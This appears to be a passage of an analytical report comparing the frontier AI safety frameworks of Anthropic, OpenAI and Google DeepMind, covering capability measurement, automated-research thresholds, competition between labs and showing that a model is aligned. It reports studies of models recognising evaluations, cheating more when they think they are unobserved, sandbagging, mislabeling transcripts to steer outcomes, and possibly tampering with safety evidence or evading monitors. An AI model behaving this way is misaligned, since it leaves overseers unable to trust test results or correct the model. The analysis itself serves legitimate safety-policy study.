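Measurement is the first of the three difficulties that could serve as a diagnosis, and it might be the main one. OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on how much more a novice could do with the model than with only the tools of 2021. Nobody can test that directly, because it would mean letting novices try to build a weapon. OpenAI instead asks the model questions about five stages of the process, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. It also checks whether the model can use tools, for instance to order materials online. Someone then has to judge how much a model that scores well on those questions would help a novice succeed in the laboratory.

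OpenAI admits that these dangers are hard to measure. It calls its automated tests "proxies" and backs them up with slower studies, such as laboratory experiments and questioning by experts. It also says that any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities gives "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because outsiders keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. This is close to the diagnosis of the imaginary company Northgate, and it names a cause.

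Northgate concludes that it will never relax its filters because of a low score, but OpenAI makes no such commitment. If a model stays below the expected scores on the automated tests, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may decide that it has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. The company says it takes the uncertainty into account and will revisit its tests as needed, which hardly constrains it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second edition, says the framework gives no details of the capability tests. Outsiders therefore can't see how much OpenAI allows for test scores being only a lower bound on capability.

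OpenAI also made its public results less detailed when it dropped the Low and Medium grades, which had played no part in its decisions. Mowshowitz concedes that every decent model was already at least Medium, but he found the lower grades useful for comparing models on a scale from no danger at all to a model that nobody should train further. With two thresholds, a model that barely helps a novice and one that almost reaches High get the same public result.

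Google DeepMind gives a slightly different reason that measurement is hard. Other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities than the company puts into assessing them, so its tests have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because no outside group is likely to try harder than Google to automate Google's research. The company can therefore use its own experience of how much its models speed up the work. Its alert thresholds help it deal with weak measurement by leaving a margin before a model reaches a critical level. The company says it may move the thresholds if progress becomes too fast for that margin.

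But the margin depends on the same tests. If the assessment indicates that a model has reached no threshold, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable for further development and release. Elsewhere the company describes the science of risk assessment as "still developing" and says its judgments will often be partly subjective. It doesn't say what happens when the assessors are unsure, except at the stealth and awareness level, which a model reaches if they can't rule out the danger.

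Anthropic has changed the most in response to this problem. In its October 2024 changelog entry, it wrote that "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to say how large a buffer to keep between its current models and a threshold. Its earlier policy had used a sixfold buffer and set aside 1 percent of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic replaced both with general requirements. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they could miss new risks or raise the alarm too soon, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Staff now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

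The company treated safeguards the same way. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped this promise, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. A model might become very good at speeding up AI research while remaining mediocre at chemistry, and a single list of controls for "the next level" would then be wrong for one ability or the other.

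Anthropic's 2026 rewrite completed the change. Anthropic says that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary, so it now describes the argument a developer should make. At the automated research threshold, that argument has to hold even if the attackers are backed by a leading state or are the developer's own employees, up to the chief executive.

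Anthropic's account of why evaluation is difficult is the nearest thing to a diagnosis of the measurement problem in the three documents, and its policy follows from that account. If evaluation were a mature science, a fixed list of tests and controls would be simpler and easier to enforce, and Anthropic would have little reason to give it up. But a company that doesn't know how wide its safety margin should be can either choose a very wide one or drop the fixed figure and judge each case. Anthropic chose to judge each case, but the difficulty it describes would have justified a very wide margin at least as well. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

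In 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It gives competition between developers as the reason for this larger change, and does not present measurement as its main problem either.

### Rewriting the automated research threshold

A company has to define an ability before it can measure it, and Anthropic has found automated AI research very hard to define. The danger is that AI systems could speed up their own development and reach every other threshold sooner than anyone has prepared for.

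Anthropic introduced the threshold in October 2024, for systems that can significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1, in March 2025, split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", roughly the growth in computing power and training efficiency combined.

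In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework replaced earlier thresholds with a broader one for automated research and development. Five weeks later, version 3.1 changed how the company would decide whether a model had met that threshold. Anthropic described most of version 3.1 as clarification, but said this part included some substantive changes to match what it had meant all along.

Under the current test, in version 3.4 from July 2026, a model can qualify in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes a lot to automation and seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The new rate has to be double what Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest progress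 it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such help.

Doubling the rate is a bigger step than it sounds. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power grows threefold and the efficiency of the training methods also grows threefold. Together these give

3 × 3 = 9,

so a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale. Double the rate means two normal years of progress in one. Since the second year multiplies what the first achieved, the result is

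9 × 9 = 81,

and not 18. The company adds that this is different from doubling the productivity of its researchers, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

The July edition settled whether AI crosses the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown, a question that had come up at Anthropic. Suppose that progress without AI's help would have slowed to threefold a year, perhaps because computing power had become harder to get, and that AI tools brought it back up to ninefold. A ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row, so AI has doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been. But the rate is no higher than before the slowdown, so under version 3.4 the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic's reason is that the rate could well stay level as AI keeps offsetting the slowdown, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway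 process.

That definition is reasonable but demanding. An AI system producing half of the progress would not cross the line if everything else slowed down. Anthropic has also removed the 2025 entry-level researcher threshold from the list without replacing it. It says it might be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with lighter safeguards.

Anthropic kept redefining the threshold as its models got closer to it, which could look suspicious, although METR (2026), in observations from September 23, thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The published text also supports a more innocent explanation, that the threshold is hard to define. Anthropic writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the other companies' versions suggest that this is true. Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires AI progress to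 be "substantially" faster than historical rates but gives no number. OpenAI's Critical level requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In Anthropic's example, a full year at that speed would bring five years of progress, or 9⁵, which is about 59,000-fold. OpenAI reasonably calls this measure a "lagging indicator", since models will have advanced further by the time anyone has confirmed several months of such progress.

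### Models that suspect a test

The companies' remarks about measurement mostly concern testers who fail to bring out a model's full abilities. A newer problem is that the model may recognize the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, studied this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Four models played a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and examined whether the models could tell such a scenario from real use.

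By the end of 2026, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The companion paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models.

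A model can consider that it might be in a test and then behave as it would have anyway, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show that the test results were wrong. Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal states to count the audit transcripts in which awareness of a test was connected to an actual choice. The figure was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offered little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

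In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) describes a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being tested. It used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of its attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous model, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with an exploitable flaw. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a company that relied on honeypots would have thought the new model much more honest than it was.

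OpenAI's researchers found an error in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect. They did better when given the correct purpose and worse when given a wrong one. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might, for instance, bypass a restriction that it would respect in real use.

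These results complicate the idea of a lower bound. Failing to draw out an ability only makes a model look weaker than it is, so a company can correct for that by assuming the worst. But a model that guesses at the purpose of a behavior test may look better or worse than it is, and no fixed margin corrects for both. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects this problem to become harder to detect because more capable models should be better at hiding what they have noticed.

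Most thresholds in the frameworks concern what a model can do, so test awareness threatens them mainly through sandbagging. OpenAI's written response to sandbagging is to use a testing method that overcomes it, or else assume a conservative upper limit for what the model could have scored. This would be a real change of approach, because the company would act on what a model might be able to do instead of on its test result. But sandbagging is still a Research Category, and OpenAI gives no threshold at which the response has to begin. Hsu and Arnesen say the company is starting to track the gap between tests and real use, which could supply such a threshold.

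Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and cites this as a reason it can't guarantee it will always meet its own recommendations on misaligned models. At the automated research threshold, it wants developers to consider that AI systems may have tampered with much of the key evidence. It also plans to examine its models' internal workings as part of its alignment assessments, which makes it less dependent on their behavior in tests.

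Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk from misalignment in any model that reaches its stealth and situational awareness level. The company can accept that risk without further safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. For a model this aware of its situation, behavior in tests is poor evidence that it lacks those tendencies, and the company doesn't say what other evidence it would require.

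## Whether the frameworks face the problem of competition between companies

Even a company with perfect tests would control only its own models. If the tests showed that its next model was dangerous and it stopped work for a year, its rivals could carry on, and the customers, investors and researchers it lost might go to a less careful company. Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone would be safer if all the companies were careful, but a company that is careful alone bears the whole burden and may achieve very little.

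An invented example shows when stopping alone would help. Three developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the three risks are independent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9703,

so the total risk is about 2.97 percent. If one developer stops, the chance of a safe year rises to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and the total risk falls to 1.99 percent. But the other two may take more risks once the careful one has gone. They might hurry to win its customers, or miss the safety research it used to publish. If the risk from each of them rises to about 1.5 percent, the total is back where it started. If it rises any further, the careful developer has made the world more dangerous by stopping.

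The break-even point depends on how many developers there are and which one stops. If there were six developers at 1 percent each and one stopped, the other five would only have to reach about 1.2 percent each to cancel the benefit. If the careful developer had a risk of 0.5 percent and its two rivals 1.25 percent each, the total would again be 2.97 percent, but the rivals' risk would have to grow by only a fifth, rather than by half, to cancel the benefit of the careful one stopping. Rivals might instead slow down because they no longer feared falling behind, and then stopping would remove more than the careful developer's own share of the risk.

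The assumption that one developer's risk is independent of its rivals' holds better for accidents than for misuse. A developer that stops building new models can't lose control of one, whatever its rivals do. But if one chatbot is withdrawn, a biology graduate who wants to misuse it can switch to another that is just as good, so the withdrawal may hardly reduce the risk.

### Anthropic's explanation

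Anthropic says it rewrote its policy in 2026 because of a collective action problem. In the earlier version, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. It now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer study safety. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

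Competition had been in Anthropic's policy since 2023, but only as an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes how the exception grew. The first edition let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also have put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Under the third edition, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards than before and promises more only if its rivals do more or it has a clear lead. Previously, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones.

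A diagnosis has to name the main difficulty, explain its cause, and favor some responses over others. The passage clearly names a difficulty. It also favors a response, because it explains why Anthropic publishes one list of safeguards for itself and a stricter list for the industry. A company whose main problem was unreliable tests would have no reason to publish two lists, since its tests would be equally unreliable whatever its rivals did.

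The passage is weaker on the cause, because Anthropic doesn't explain why other developers would go ahead. The right response depends on the reason. An agreement that all the companies can verify might be enough if each would prefer to slow down but fears that the others won't. But a rival that sees everyone else's caution as its chance to take the lead will refuse to sign. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, thinks the second case is closer to the truth. He doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, and he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also gives a different main reason for the rewrite, which is that the old policy had design flaws.

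Anthropic's preferred long-term remedy, outside bodies with authority over all frontier developers, could work whether rival companies would bargain or race. But it needs governments to act, and until they do, how a company should behave depends on which it expects from its rivals. Anthropic has therefore published a diagnosis, but an incomplete one.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on its competitors. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the automated research threshold.

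| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises | When the promise lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
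| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it can | No stated end, but one competitor without such an argument is enough to take Anthropic out of the scenario |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | No stated end, but the promise doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic more |

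The first scenario may already be partly true. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the automated research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. If a model that does meet it is imminent, the promise depends on whether Anthropic has a lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that any lead will probably be less than a month.

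Anthropic's promise to delay in this scenario is also easier to end than to trigger. It takes effect only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing it is ahead. A credible report of a strong rival model might be enough to end a delay.

Clear evidence about competitors will be hard to get, because companies hide this kind of information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative to avoid helping other developers move faster. Even with that access, the evaluators could not say for certain where Anthropic stood. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's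 July models was low, but called it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic will know much less about its rivals. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its judgment.

The second scenario requires evidence that every serious competitor has good safeguards. If one close rival had excellent safeguards and another kept its safeguards secret, Anthropic would not have to match the first rival's overall level of protection.

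Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one developer is careless, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that pausing alone in such a race could do harm. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the three scenarios. But it firmly promises to delay only when it is safely ahead or when everyone else is already careful, and those are the cases in which a delay would set it back least. Karnofsky sees the scenarios mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and expects them to do little good or harm.

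The third promise is the most practical. It applies to any model, so Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether somebody has crossed a threshold. For example, if a rival published a filter that stopped many more jailbreaks without using more computing power, Anthropic would have to make a serious attempt to match it. Williams and Freund welcome the promise because it supports a "race to the top", and they encourage other companies to copy it. But it won't help with expensive safeguards, which competition discourages most.

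### OpenAI's adjustment clause and Google's conditions

OpenAI deals with competition in a short section of its framework called "Marginal risk". Another developer might develop or release a model with High or Critical capability and give it weaker safeguards than OpenAI would. This could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may change the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

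- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

For example, a rival might release a model that can help the biology graduate make a known weapon and whose filters anyone can get around in an hour. OpenAI could then relax its own biology filters, but it would have to say so and keep them stronger than the rival's.

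The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI's third condition partly answers this criticism by stopping the company from going below the worst developer, but OpenAI could still come close. If every company adopted the same clause, they could all end up just above the weakest competitor, much the same outcome that Anthropic warns about.

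Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging this publicly. Outsiders would learn if OpenAI formally lowered its requirements, but they might not learn that the group had judged existing safeguards sufficient partly because of a rival's model.

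Google explains more of the problem. It calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good", the economists' term for something that benefits people whether or not they help pay for it. It warns that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. For example, if two companies have equally dangerous models and one guards its weights badly, thieves will target that company, and the other's expensive security will do little to protect the public.

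Google therefore recommends security levels for the whole field. For models that can fully automate AI research, it recommends the highest of these, level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Williams and Freund describe level 4 as protection against theft by states. Google emphasizes that the whole field must adopt it, but doesn't explain how it would persuade the field to do so, and doesn't promise to reach level 4 alone.

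Google's framework also lets the company accept a model with less than the recommended security if it judges that security adequate, for instance because it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every company followed this rule, each could cite the others' security to justify its own, and none would have to improve. OpenAI's clause is stricter in this respect, since matching a careless rival is not enough and OpenAI has to announce the change.

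Google is more careful than OpenAI about when to compare itself with others. In deciding whether it can release a model that people might misuse, Google may consider whether another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. It doesn't list that factor for automated AI research or misalignment, whereas OpenAI's clause covers all its tracked categories, including AI that improves itself. Google doesn't explain why it treats these risks differently, but the distinction makes sense, because someone who wants to misuse a model can switch to another company's, while one company's loss of control over a model doesn't make another company's model any safer.

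Of the three companies, only Anthropic both explains the problem of competition and reorganizes its policy around it. Google explains why safeguards achieve less when one company adopts them alone, but draws few conclusions about what it should do. OpenAI gives two sentences of explanation to justify an exception.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The exceptions at OpenAI and Google rely on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds to what others already pose. Absolute risk is the total risk from a model, regardless of what other developers have released. A model that could help thousands of people make a weapon has a high absolute risk, but its marginal risk may be low if five similar models are already available.

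Developers can reasonably consider marginal risk, because a safeguard that only sends the biology graduate to a different website achieves little. But every developer can use the same argument. In the invented example, each of the three developers can truthfully say that about two-thirds of the risk would remain if it stopped. If all three continue for that reason, the total risk stays at 2.97 percent. Mowshowitz makes this objection, "Reality does not grade on a curve," when discussing faults that OpenAI shares with its rivals.

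Anthropic has the most detailed rules on this. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total, and each Risk Report must discuss the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it has to publish four more things:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
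- how the comparison affected its decision
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors) must approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

These rules make the argument harder to use quietly, but they have a gap. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that keeps in mind the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, yet those risks are not fixed. Anthropic hopes to influence other developers by setting an example, and its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If a company can influence its rivals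 by example, it can presumably make them less safe by lowering its own standards.

The case against stopping alone depends on how much riskier the other developers would become. In the example, it depends on whether their risk stays near 1 percent or rises past 1.5 percent. None of the three frameworks contains even a rough estimate of this. Anthropic's required comparison with competitors comes closest, but it covers what rivals can do and how they protect their models, not how they would react if Anthropic stopped. OpenAI has to judge whether relaxing its own safeguards would increase the overall risk, which is a different question. Google observes that a new release probably adds little risk when similar models have few safeguards, but gives no figure.

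Nobody could calculate the effects of a pause precisely, but a company could say what it expects. For example, it might expect to lose half its customers during a six-month pause, mostly to one particular rival whose safeguards are worse in specified ways. Others could then check whether these claims were plausible. Anthropic's statement that pausing alone "could" make the world less safe is true, but without specific claims like these, it doesn't show that a pause would be a mistake.

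### The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite

Karnofsky, who speaks for himself and not for Anthropic, has made the fullest defense of the rewrite. He thinks that if Anthropic paused to raise the alarm without compelling evidence of high risk, it would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic has already faced this problem with biological misuse. It strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after an expensive randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

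Williams and Freund are more hopeful about a pause. They think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective action problem. They would not expect the same reaction if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then justified a release. Karnofsky's argument is strongest while the evidence is ambiguous, and weaker if outside experts can confirm the danger. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising it in advance, when nobody can specify those circumstances well.

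Karnofsky's other main argument is that the new policy is likely to make Anthropic more candid about its risks, because less is at stake. Under the old policy, the company might have had to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

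The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the automated research threshold, which might have been harder if a pause had followed automatically. But Zinner reports that METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how much progress had accelerated. Anthropic had written that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to the threshold. A company that no longer has to pause may still have commercial reasons to be vague about its progress.

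Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and they compare three things Anthropic could have done. It could have left its promise to pause in place and honored it, which would have meant falling behind. It could have left the promise in place and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and offered more transparency. They prefer the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

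But Williams and Freund also argue that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, if only strong regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign for it harder than it had by early 2026. Karnofsky answers that sufficient regulation doesn't look likely, and Williams and Freund acknowledge that the political environment is difficult. Their criticism may also be weaker now, because Amodei's November essay proposes legislation.

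A harsher criticism is that companies mention competition to excuse weaker promises. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, made this complaint about its adjustment clause, writing in a LinkedIn message that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs the company's decisions. Williams and Freund similarly worry that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's might copy its retreat from the promise to pause without copying its Risk Reports.

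The reply is that competition affected these companies long before they wrote about it. Anthropic's promises always had an escape clause, so the company had never quite offered the unconditional commitments that some readers relied on. Stating the condition prominently is more honest than leaving it in a footnote.

That reply works for promises that could make a company lose its position, such as a year's pause, which a rival could use to take the lead. But competition is a poor reason to avoid the less demanding promises that Williams and Freund suggest, such as minimum staffing for safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. A board vote at Anthropic would give rivals little time to gain ground.

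## Whether the frameworks face the problem of showing that a model is aligned

An agreement to slow down would give every developer more time, but each would still have to decide when a model was safe to rely on. For misuse, a company can answer much of that question by attacking its own safeguards. It can hire people to act as a biology graduate trying to misuse the model, and fix any weaknesses they find in the filters. Even a clever graduate would have no influence over how the company runs its tests or records the results.

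A misaligned model might have that influence. AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyze data, some of it for safety research, so a model could affect the evidence about itself or its successors. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues saw a small version of this in high-stakes simulations, where some models mislabeled transcripts to shape what happened later. Real companies give models similar jobs.

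There is another problem, which doesn't require any deceit. A model may behave well in every test and badly in some situation that nobody tested. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests and the model behaves well in all of them. If it actually misbehaved 3 times in 10,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05,

so the company can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower than that. But a model that carries out a million tasks a day could still misbehave up to 300 times a day. And the calculation only works if real tasks resemble the tests. If the model misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, the company could run ten million tests and still not know how often that will happen.

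A low rate of misbehavior is also less reassuring in a more capable model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic called its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more harm when it fails.

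### What the three frameworks ask for

| Company | When its rules on misalignment apply | What it wants a developer to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When people rely heavily on a model that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit serious sabotage | A strong argument that its models won't commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| OpenAI | Before large-scale internal use of a model with High capability for cyberattacks; less clearly in other cases | That at least one of five claims covers each plausible known route to severe harm |
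| Google | When a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level or one of the automated research levels | That the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety case (a structured argument for safety) at the automated research levels |

Anthropic comes closest to explaining why it is hard to show that a model is aligned. It expects the danger to appear first inside AI companies, where models could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It also warns that models may manipulate tests. Together, these points identify a cause of the difficulty, which is that models can influence some of the evidence used to judge whether models are safe.

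Anthropic says the developer's argument may be simple at first and rely mostly on what models can't yet do. Later, the argument will probably need restrictions on what models can access, monitoring of what they do, tests showing that they couldn't commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. But Anthropic doesn't explain how a developer could get that last kind of evidence, which is the hardest part of the argument, from a model that manipulates tests. For its own models, Anthropic promises to report on their abilities, their tendencies and its monitoring. It expects to meet the recommendation but doesn't guarantee that it will.

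Anthropic's earlier policy had a firmer rule. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to write a sabotage report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it reached the threshold. It therefore began explaining how it had handled such risks before its policy strictly required it to.

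OpenAI offers a choice of five claims:

- The model can't carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It consistently applies human values in new settings, and shows few enough signs of deception or scheming.
- It consistently follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems will detect and stop harmful actions.
- The model lacks the access it would need to do harm.

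OpenAI links these claims to cyberattacks because a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get around the company's restrictions and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose track of every other risk. This explains why misalignment could undermine the rest of the framework, but not why alignment is hard to demonstrate.

The gap is clearest in the claim about human values. OpenAI lists "generalization from specified or trained values" among the safeguards that could support this claim. But nobody knows how to guarantee that trained values carry over to new settings, so Rumelt would call this a blue-sky objective.

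OpenAI's proposal for testing its monitors is much better. Staff would train a model to be as hostile as they like, or play the part of one themselves, and check whether the monitors catch it. The result doesn't depend on whether the real model is honest, so a company that uses this approach can admit that it doesn't know whether its model is aligned and still say something useful about the risk. However, OpenAI doesn't say it prefers this approach to the others on its list, which it calls illustrative.

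Google treats misalignment and automated AI research as one subject in version 3.1. It says misalignment risks may begin at the stealth and situational awareness level and may become severe at the automated research levels, along with misuse and wider risks to society. Google reasons that a model able to speed up AI research may reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks.

The combination makes sense because a scheming model that does the work of a research team can do much more damage than one that only helps students with essays. It also leads Google to cover high-risk internal uses as well as public releases. But this is a threat model, since it identifies where misalignment would do the most harm, not why Google might fail to notice it. The rules also have a gap, because Google must reduce the misalignment risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model or putting it to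 high-risk internal use, but not before developing it further.

### What OpenAI has said since its critics complained

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, wrote the most detailed criticism of OpenAI's rules on misalignment. He thought the rules in the second edition were a clear improvement on those in the first. In the first edition, OpenAI wrote one sentence on the subject, asking for "dependable evidence" that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks unless told to. In the second, OpenAI takes misalignment during internal use seriously.

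He mainly objects that OpenAI never says how sure it has to be. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that could apply to any danger. When OpenAI announced the framework, it promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice, but the framework lists types of evidence without specifying how much would be enough. Because the five claims are alternatives, the company can also choose the one easiest to support.

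Stein-Perlman is most worried about the claims that rest on a model's values or obedience. OpenAI would support them with hostile testing, large-scale use in realistic settings and the record of earlier deployments. He argues that such tests can't provide strong evidence against scheming, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. OpenAI does list "undermining safeguards" as a research category, but he points out that the section on misalignment hardly considers the possibility. He also wanted High capability in AI research to trigger the safeguards against misalignment, but it triggers only security controls.

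OpenAI has since partly addressed this problem. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on monitoring, alignment and containment as more urgent "across all stages of the training process" after the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. That goes further than a rule that applies mainly before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's researchers also found a gap between safety tests and real use, which supports Stein-Perlman's doubts about tests, although the models did worse in the tests.

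An outsider still cannot tell from any of this how much assurance is enough. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters in August that the company had set requirements for safe development and that they "vary with the level of risk that we see". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported her remarks and asked whether the next framework would make the emergency safeguards permanent. Until OpenAI publishes that framework, the 2025 wording remains in effect and the objection still applies.

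### The argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

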